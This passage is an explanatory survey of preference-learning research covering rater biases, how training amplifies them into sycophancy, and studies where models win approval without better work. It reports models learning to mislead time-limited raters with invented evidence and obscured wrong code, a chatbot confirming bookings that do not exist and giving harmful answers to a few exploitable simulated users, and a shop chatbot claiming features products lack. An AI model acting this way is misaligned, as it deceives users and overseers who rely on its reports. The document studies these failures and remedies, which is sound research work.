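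*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that if people choose by a shared reward, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward rises in every round until only the highest-scoring outputs remain. The proof assumes that each new model copies the chosen outputs perfectly. When people choose from very many candidates, one round multiplies each output's probability by e^r, where r is its reward, as training with a KL penalty of λ = 1 does. After t rounds the effect is the same as training with λ = 1/t, so the optimisation grows stronger with every round, even if nobody intends it. Ten rounds of choosing and imitating are equivalent to λ = 0.1.

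The researchers illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using an image classifier to simulate people's choices. When the classifier favoured aeroplanes, aeroplanes took over within ten rounds. When it favoured any image that it could classify confidently, the ten classes still became more and more unequal, although nothing in the rule mentioned a class. ("Which biases do raters pass on, and how does training enlarge them?" covers such side effects.)

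People's tastes may also adapt to what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that the outcome can then depend on which type of output has an early advantage. In its CIFAR-10 test, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds when the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, and cats became dominant when they initially preferred cats. But the users' tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's outputs per round, so the result would have been much the same if they had stayed fixed.

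### Mixing in real data

The standard remedy is to include real examples in every round. If the real data in the two-type example is 60% A, A's share settles at 64.6% when real data makes up half of each training set, 84% when it makes up a tenth, and 98% when it makes up a hundredth.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can drift. Write K for the number of candidates per pick and ρ for the number of picks per real example. If ρ is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the real data never exceeds

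−log(1 − ρ(K − 1)).

With two candidates and one pick for every two real examples, the limit is 0.69. With four candidates, as on Midjourney, the guarantee holds only if picks make up less than a quarter of the training set. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the two-type example is stable as long as the training set includes some real data.

The classes stayed roughly balanced in Ferbach's experiments when two-thirds of the training set was real, and in Wei's when 90% was. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) cites earlier work in which even a small reserve of real data kept training stable. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) notes that researchers haven't agreed on the right ratio. One possible reason, based on the arithmetic above, is that a small reserve is enough to stop B from disappearing, but keeping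 B near its original share takes much more real data.

Choosing the real data carefully can reduce the amount needed. Wei and colleagues wanted four of the ten classes to each make up at least 8% of the outputs. With an even mix of real images as half the training set, those classes each made up only 5.9% to 7.7%. With a mix weighted towards the four classes as just a third of the training set, they each made up 8.4% to 11.3%. The weighted mix cost slightly more because the researchers had priced images of those classes much higher.

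Real data is a weaker defence against people who pick bad outputs on purpose. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of it didn't undo the damage. ("How do people game the feedback?" covers deliberate attacks.)

### Disagreement can preserve variety

Whether B survives also depends on why people choose it 40% of the time. If everyone slightly prefers A but chooses inconsistently, A takes over however many candidates people see. If instead 60% of people always want A and 40% always want B, the number of candidates matters. With two, A still takes over, because someone who wants B often sees two As and has to pick one. With four, most people find what they want, and A settles at about 68%.

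*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for large numbers of candidates. If different picks follow different tastes, and the tastes are distinct enough, the model keeps producing outputs for each taste without any real data. On CIFAR-10, when all picks followed a single taste, the model ended up producing essentially one class of image. With two equally common tastes, its outputs were as varied as an even mix of about three classes, and with five tastes, about five.

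The result depended heavily on the balance between the two tastes. When one taste decided 70% of the picks and the other 30%, the model again produced almost only one class.

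## Which biases do raters pass on, and how does training enlarge them?

Raters often favour answers that are longer, more heavily formatted, more confident or more agreeable, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. These preferences can be weak in the labels, but training can make them much stronger, because a small difference in reward can greatly change how often a model gives one kind of answer.

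### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with reinforcement learning on three kinds of preferences. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens with human comparisons of answers to general questions, from 203 to 257 with upvotes on a technical forum, and from 59 to 94 with machine-generated preferences for dialogue.

The researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training to see how much of the higher reward came from length. If the reward rises by 1 point overall but by only 0.1 among answers of similar length, longer answers account for 90% of the gain. By this measure, length accounted for 98% of the gain with human comparisons, 73% with machine-generated preferences and 47% with upvotes.

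The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. On the general questions, AI judges preferred the resulting model to the starting one 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. Results on the other two tasks were equally close.

The preference data leaned only slightly towards longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a similarly small difference in another dataset, where chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Yet scores from the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on human comparisons had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When they balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. This suggests the reward model had learned little apart from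 length.

Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a test on school mathematics in which a language model expanded correct answers to an average of 477 words. An older reward model gave the wordy versions higher scores, while some of the best current ones penalised them.

### Formatting, refusals and other traits

Length is easy to count, but developers may not think to look for other biases. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds them without a list of biases to check. It represents the two answers in each pair as lists of numbers that capture their content, then subtracts one list from the other. From the results, a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, about four of which apply to any one pair. A language model looks at examples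 of each kind and describes the trait that differs. A regression then estimates how much each trait changes an answer's chance of being preferred when the difference in length is held fixed.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. These include votes by visitors to LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots; HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful or harmless answer; and Community Alignment, with raters from five countries.

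| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
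| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

HH-RLHF raters disliked answers that helped with violent or illegal requests, while LMArena voters often voted against answers that refused toxic requests. Developers who mix these datasets train on conflicting preferences. Movva and colleagues think raters disliked the topic of sustainability because it had nothing to do with their questions, but a reward model could learn to mark it down even where it is relevant.

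Formatting consistently affected which answers raters chose. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points, although an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. How much a model can learn about formatting also depends on the answers raters see. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), one answer had more structured formatting than the other in 71% of pairs from a chatbot arena, 47% in MultiPref and 20% in PRISM.

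Reward models pick up these biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks among the cues that reward models exploit. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena votes, and it picked the safest answer 8.9% of the time on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. After they reversed the labels on 1,000 pairs in which the votes had gone against refusals, it scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. They did not train a generative model on these votes, so the effect on generated outputs remains unmeasured.

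The descriptions also leave part of people's choices unexplained. They achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, on data that excluded questions with objectively correct answers. The traits they associate with winning responses also may not be what caused people to choose those responses.

### Letting people correct the description

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, start from possible reasons for a choice instead of observed differences. A language model lists reasons for choosing each of two options, then groups them into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as "humour intensity" for films. The researchers locate each dimension in the numerical representation of the options and fit a person's choices using only those dimensions. They can then show the person what the model has inferred and ask for corrections.

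In a test of this, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, each making 20 choices. Predictions of choices left out of the fitting were 8.1 points more accurate for dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate for films when they used the named dimensions instead of the same number of random ones. When people could keep or remove each inference, accuracy rose by another 4.5 points for dilemmas but did not improve for films. People still preferred the corrected summaries of their taste in films, so their approval is weak evidence that a summary is accurate.

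There is not yet good evidence that the method works on feedback for chatbots. Its 15 dimensions for chatbot answers, which include conciseness, structure and clarity, captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. No raters tested these dimensions. The method may also miss a bias that nobody would give as a reason, while Movva's method could find it.

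### Confident tone

People can mistake confidence for accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed several models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer sounded assertive. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers.

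Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. Better answers may also sound more assured, so this doesn't show that tone caused the higher scores. But factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals did, so training on a single overall score could teach a model to sound correct without improving its accuracy.

The evidence from trained models is mixed. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained on a large amount of human feedback, was more assertive than other models whose answers had similar quality scores. They call this finding preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways. Movva and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on HH-RLHF made models more overconfident, which fits its raters' dislike of uncertainty. PRISM's raters preferred neutrality to definite opinions, but they were discussing subjects such as abortion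 and religion, so the effect of a confident tone depends on the topic.

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also examined existing preference data and found that people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities (as recounted by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026).

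Agreement is often appropriate, though, as when a user correctly believes that twelve minutes gives a hard-boiled egg. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI grader assess both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a check of 299 answers, the grader matched the majority judgment of three researchers 92% of the time. The team applied it to three datasets.

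| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference (more minus less) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

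The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in two of the datasets it is stronger where the user is right than where the user makes an invalid moral claim. Voters in Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), by contrast, favoured agreement most on invalid claims about morals and relationships, where a person may most need someone to disagree. The preference there was also stronger when more was at stake.

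In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against an AI judge rather than on these human labels. The judge's instructions emphasised either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. After 10 training steps, models trained to honour the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained to honour the opposites. The difference grew steadily, reaching 3 points after 1,000 steps (39.9% against 36.9%). Randomly chosen values, however, produced differences in both directions.

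### How training enlarges a preference

Shapira and colleagues explain when a weak preference becomes a strong tendency. Their argument starts from the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, which multiplies each starting answer's probability by a weight of e^(r/λ). A trait becomes more common if answers that have it carry more weight, on average, than answers that don't. Write g = 1 for an answer with the trait and g = 0 for one without it. The change in the trait's share is

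Cov(g, e^(r/λ)) / average of e^(r/λ),

where the covariance (a measure of how two quantities vary together) and the average both come from the starting model's answers.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 30% of the starting model's answers endorse it. Endorsements score 1 and corrections score 0. With λ = 1, endorsements have a weight of 2.72 and corrections 1, so the average weight is 1.52. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72, or 0.36. Dividing it by the average weight gives 0.24, so the share of endorsements rises from 30% to 54%. With λ = 0.5, it rises to 76%. Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers would also raise it to 76%, because an endorsement is chosen whenever at least one of the four answers is an endorsement.

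The starting share also matters, because training adds few answers that endorse the belief if the model rarely gave them before. If only 1% of answers endorsed it at the start, the share would reach just 2.7% with λ = 1.

Average rewards don't always predict the outcome, because the exponential gives so much weight to rare high scores. Suppose endorsements still earn 1, while 19 in 20 corrections earn 0 and 1 in 20 earns 5, so that corrections average 0.25. With weak optimisation (λ = 4), endorsements rise from 30% to 33%. With stronger optimisation (λ = 1), they fall to 12%, because the few high-scoring corrections gain so much weight. Rare, very high-scoring flattery could have the opposite effect.

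### How rater bias creates the reward gap

The reward gap comes from pairs in which one answer endorses the false belief and the other corrects it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between the two answers is the log-odds that raters choose the endorsement, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that they choose it. Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over all such pairs. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, endorsements earn a higher average reward whenever the average log-odds are positive. If it can't, the average has to be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors on these pairs.

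Raters can prefer endorsements of a false belief in most pairs, and corrections can still get a higher average reward. Suppose raters choose the endorsement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. The log-odds of choosing the endorsement are +0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and favors corrections.

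A small but consistent bias among raters can have a large effect. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable of two answers won 59% of the time. If raters favoured answers that endorse false beliefs at the same rate, the reward gap would be 0.36. A model that began by endorsing false beliefs 30% of the time would then do so 38% of the time with λ = 1 and 94% with λ = 0.1. Real training may stop well short of the ideal solution these figures assume, but because the result also depends on λ, an audit of the labels alone can't predict how sycophantic the model will be.

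Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kind, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters, models trained on ratings from people who judge answers to their own prompts should be more sycophantic than models trained on ratings from independent raters. The datasets above don't clearly support this. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts and strongly favour agreement on invalid moral claims, but Community Alignment's raters also start their own conversations and show almost no such preference.

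### Testing the theory

To test the theory, the researchers took questions with known answers and either added a user's tentative suggestion, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure," or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's view and 64 that put accuracy first. They then scored the answers with open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons.

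On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then used best-of-n with a different generative model. As n grew, sycophantic answers became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. That model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

The reward gap may partly reflect style. The instructions that produced endorsements could also have made them more encouraging, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. A few prompts, including one about the model's favourite colour, had no false belief to correct. The reward models were also small by current standards. Still, the sign of the gap predicted which way behaviour moved, which is the result the theory depends on.

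### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount c from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. The right amount is

c = λ log(W₁/W₀),

where W₁ is the average weight, e^(r/λ), of the starting model's endorsements and W₀ is that of its corrections. If the result is negative, no penalty is necessary. In the first example c is 1 for any λ, which cancels the endorsements' advantage and keeps their share at 30%. The reward still ranks answers within each group as before. Among all models that endorse the belief no more often than the starting model, this one is the closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary training would have produced.

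The penalty stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't remove what the starting model already had. It also requires a detector that identifies users' false beliefs and the answers that endorse them. People often imply their views, and an answer can support a view by leaving out the case against it. If the detector misses such answers, training will favour them. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all false-belief prompts.

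They didn't train a model with either version. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. But nobody has yet shown that the calculated penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one does. That comparison matters because changing the mix of rewards can have unwanted effects, as the GPT-4o update suggests.

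### Order and the rater's state

Raters may also favour whichever answer they see first. Order does affect AI judges, such as GPT-3.5 in the study by Bansal and colleagues. Hosking and colleagues found that what people had just seen influenced their next judgement, an effect called priming, but it is less clear how much order alone changes people's choices.

Unlike length or tone, the order in which a rater sees two answers isn't a property of either answer. If developers randomise the order, a reward model that scores each answer separately can't learn to favour answers shown first. A rater who blindly picks the first answer in 10% of pairs will be right about half the time by chance, so the effect is the same as flipping 5% of the labels. This makes the labels less reliable but doesn't favour any style. The bias favours one kind of answer only if that kind is usually shown first.

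A rater's mood or exhaustion could do more lasting damage. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Suppose 20% of labels come from strained raters, who are 15 points more likely to choose the comforting answer. A 50–50 split then becomes 53–47, a reward gap of 0.12. Training with λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by 3.3, raising its probability from 50% to 77%.

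These numbers are illustrations, and the paper has no data from raters. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, which is different work. It proposes an audit to test its hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, raters should increasingly prefer validating answers as they see more distressing material, and the resulting models should be most effusive on prompts about crisis or loneliness. Stable labels throughout a session would count against the hypothesis. Only companies that keep records of each rater's work could run the most direct test.

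### When a preference for style is legitimate

Some of these preferences are reasonable. A longer answer may include a step that a shorter one left out, and headings can make instructions easier to follow. Removing every effect of length would also remove something people value. When Singhal and colleagues rescaled the reward to limit length, answers to general questions fell from 230 tokens to 128, and AI judges still preferred them to the longer ones 49% of the time. In dialogue, the same change shortened answers only from 94 tokens to 82, but the judges preferred the shorter answers just 41% of the time. The extra length seems to have helped in dialogue but not on general questions, although AI judges can have a length bias of their own.

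Researchers separate style from substance in several ways. Movva and colleagues control for length statistically, which identifies other traits but can't show whether the extra length was useful. The mathematics test in *One Bias After Another* adds words while keeping the answer correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separate justified agreement from unjustified agreement. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from LMArena votes in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer. A reward model that simply favors length or formatting will fail on those pairs, but one that penalizes long answers could pass, so developers also need pairs in which the longer answer is better.

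### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Even a successful correction can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice scores didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

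Length, confidence and agreement tend to occur together, and each is partly a sign of quality. When a developer stops rewarding one of them, the model can learn to earn the same reward through another. One possible reason is that dropping qualifications is an easy way to shorten an answer, but it also makes the answer sound more confident.

Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a real improvement, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce the same scores on these tests, even when the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer. The difference appears only in what the model writes after training. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out both a shift to another bias and an overcorrection. They recommend applying each correction to at least two starting models and measuring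 changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. The agreement penalty would need the same check, since it also targets a single trait.

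## Can a model win approval without doing better work?

Raters can reward only what they notice. Length and headings are easy to see, but errors often aren't, and a rater may not have time to look for them. Training can therefore raise the share of answers that raters approve without raising the share that are correct.

Write c for the share of outputs that are correct, t for the share of correct outputs that raters approve, and f for the share of wrong outputs that they approve. Then

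approval = c · t + (1 − c) · f.

Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Approval is 60%. If training makes 80% of outputs correct, approval rises to 72%. If training instead makes the wrong outputs more convincing, so that raters approve 64% of them, approval also rises to 72%. Someone who sees only the approval rate can't tell the two cases apart.

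### A test with real raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured approval and correctness separately on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs for hard coding problems. Ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

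The team sampled 250 questions per task and had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The judges earned more money for being correct.

The training used three rewards. One was a reward model fitted to people's judgements, made without time limits, of arguments for this kind of question. Another was a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This was close to how the students checked programs in a pilot, where they wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with their verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between two students (0.63).

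| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely moved in any of the three. Raters facing the model trained on the task-specific reward did worse than chance.

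Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more convoluted logic, yet they could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full tests, while the program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3%.

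The raters hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training). On questions, error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general one. In programming they rose for 90%, though with ten programmers this result only just reached significance.

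When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns developers never to evaluate a model only with the reward model it trained against, and lists fresh human preferences among the alternatives. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, fresh human judgements had much the same weakness as the reward, and only the full tests and the untimed answer key exposed the problem.

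### The missing passages

Raters would presumably catch more errors with more time, but a limit of three to ten minutes isn't unusually harsh. The data worker who described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay had less time for more work. The models were small, at 7 billion parameters, and are now old, but a problem found in the code is more serious.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the experiment but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models received only a question, two answers and an argument, not the passage. A reward model could therefore score how convincing the argument sounded but had little information about whether it was true. The model in training received little more information, because the software cut each passage to about 480 tokens.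 GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the cut passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original training, the models gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repaired the setup for the general reward by giving both models full passages, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and prompting it to reason step by step. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original setup.

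In their summary, they attribute the original exploitation of the reward entirely to the missing text, but one of their results doesn't fit. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompts must have mattered too. They also repaired only one of the three settings and used no human raters, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining errors would fool people more or less often than before.

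The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problems were also missing some text, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues write, in a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. A program also has to partly work to pass two easy tests, whereas an argument about an unseen passage needn't be true.

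In a reply included in the same post, Wen's team says that cutting long inputs is common outside the largest laboratories, and that hiding the passage simulates raters who have no time to check a long source. Studying that situation is reasonable, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention either choice. The question-answering results are evidence about training against a judge that can't check the answer, but they provide little information about how often developers end up with such a judge.

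*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, it also increased weasel words (vague phrases that avoid commitment) by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1% and unverified claims by 4.2%. These three increases measure changes in wording, so they don't show that the answers became less accurate.

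### Training on simulated users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate users rather than train a chatbot on vulnerable people's reactions, which would be unethical. The simulated users gave a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on these labels with KTO, then repeated the process with the new version. The settings were emotional support, travel booking, advice on risky choices and political questions.

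In the booking setting, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and tended to disapprove when the chatbot reported it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was confirming bookings that didn't exist. In the other settings, it increasingly endorsed what the user already wanted or believed, including things that would harm them. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

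The team then changed the emotional-support setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from what they said about themselves and gave harmful answers mostly to them. Its scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

Two remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on public tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped more. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot then began steering people away from booking, which is harder to spot.

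The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward such answers, so the experiment can't measure how many real people would. They also describe one of the setups as unrealistic. The experiment does show that if such users exist, ordinary training quickly leads a model to exploit them, even when they are few. Williams and colleagues point out that hired raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

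### Asking again after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether feedback works better when people give it after learning how things turned out. In their simulated shop, a chatbot could see the price and eight features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the feature they needed scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who spent $500 on a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 scored 0.8.

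One set of models was trained on feedback given straight after a customer's conversation with the chatbot, and another on feedback given after the customer had learned whether the purchase met the requirement. As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose while the customer's real benefit fell below zero. With hindsight feedback, both rose. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback said that none did.

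Two hundred people then used one of two finished chatbots, both based on Llama 3 8B.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row supports Wen and colleagues' central claim without relying on their code. People gave the two chatbots almost the same immediate rating, although one left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

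Developers don't need to wait for real outcomes. During training, a language model simulated what happened after the purchase. The theory requires only that the simulated outcomes not depend on the chatbot's claims. They can be somewhat inaccurate, as long as the chatbot can't influence the errors. An exaggeration may still persuade a customer to buy, but the chatbot gets no reward for it because it can't make the simulated purchase turn out well.

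The hindsight model also did better outside shopping. On one test of invented facts, it scored 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the original model and 0.38 for the model trained on immediate feedback.

But a shop is an easy case, with one clear requirement and an immediate result. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need a more elaborate simulation, and advice about a career or an illness would surely need one. A language model also supplied all the training feedback, and people only tested the finished chatbots. Participants who didn't buy learned nothing new before their second rating, so that rating couldn't show whether a chatbot had wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase.

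### Labels on each step

Some work can be checked step by step, without waiting for the outcome. Suppose a child has 12 apples, buys 15 and eats 3. A solution that writes 12 + 15 = 28 and then 28 − 3 = 24 reaches the right answer through two mistakes. It would earn a reward based on the final answer, but checking each step would catch the mistakes. Reward models that score steps are called process reward models.

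*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of label on school mathematics, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Raters marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. In each row, a reward model also helped choose among 96 solutions per problem.

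| Training of the generative model | Labels behind the reward model | Wrong answers | Right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on final answers only | Final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of people's worked solutions | Final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of people's worked solutions | Steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | Final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
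| Imitation, then reinforcement | Steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Hidden mistakes fell by almost two-thirds from the first row to the second, and neither row used step labels. Most of that gain came from showing the model how people write out a solution. After that, the choice of label for the reward model made no clear difference. Even a reward model trained only on final answers gave scores that agreed better with the step labels than with its own training labels. On problems this simple, checking the steps may be the easiest way for a reward model to predict whether the answer will be right.

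Step labels are more useful on harder problems. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) credit Lightman and colleagues (2023) with showing that process reward models can beat those trained on outcomes. Lightman's team also produced PRM800K, a public set of 800,000 human step labels. Zhang's team, at Alibaba, trained one reward model on PRM800K and others on two cheaper kinds of label. For the first kind, an AI judge checked each step. For the second, a model continued the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer.

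| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Accuracy when picking the best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuing the solution | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

(F1 here combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, and is low if either is low.)

Human labels were by far the best for locating errors, with less than a third of the data. They gave no advantage in picking answers, and none of the three reward models beat a majority vote among the eight solutions, which scored 66.2%. This is partly because the picking test counts only the final answer. A reward model can lose points for correctly marking down a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, so developers who tune reward models on this test end up favouring solutions with convincing endings.

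Having a model continue a solution from a given step is a poor check of that step, because the model can recover from a mistake or fail after a correct step. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the examples where the AI judge and the continuations agreed on where the error was. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained this way reached an F1 of 73.5 and picked correct answers 67.6% of the time. On solutions with right answers but wrong steps, it found the error in 53.9% of cases, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels. More training data probably helped, but human labels were no longer the best available.

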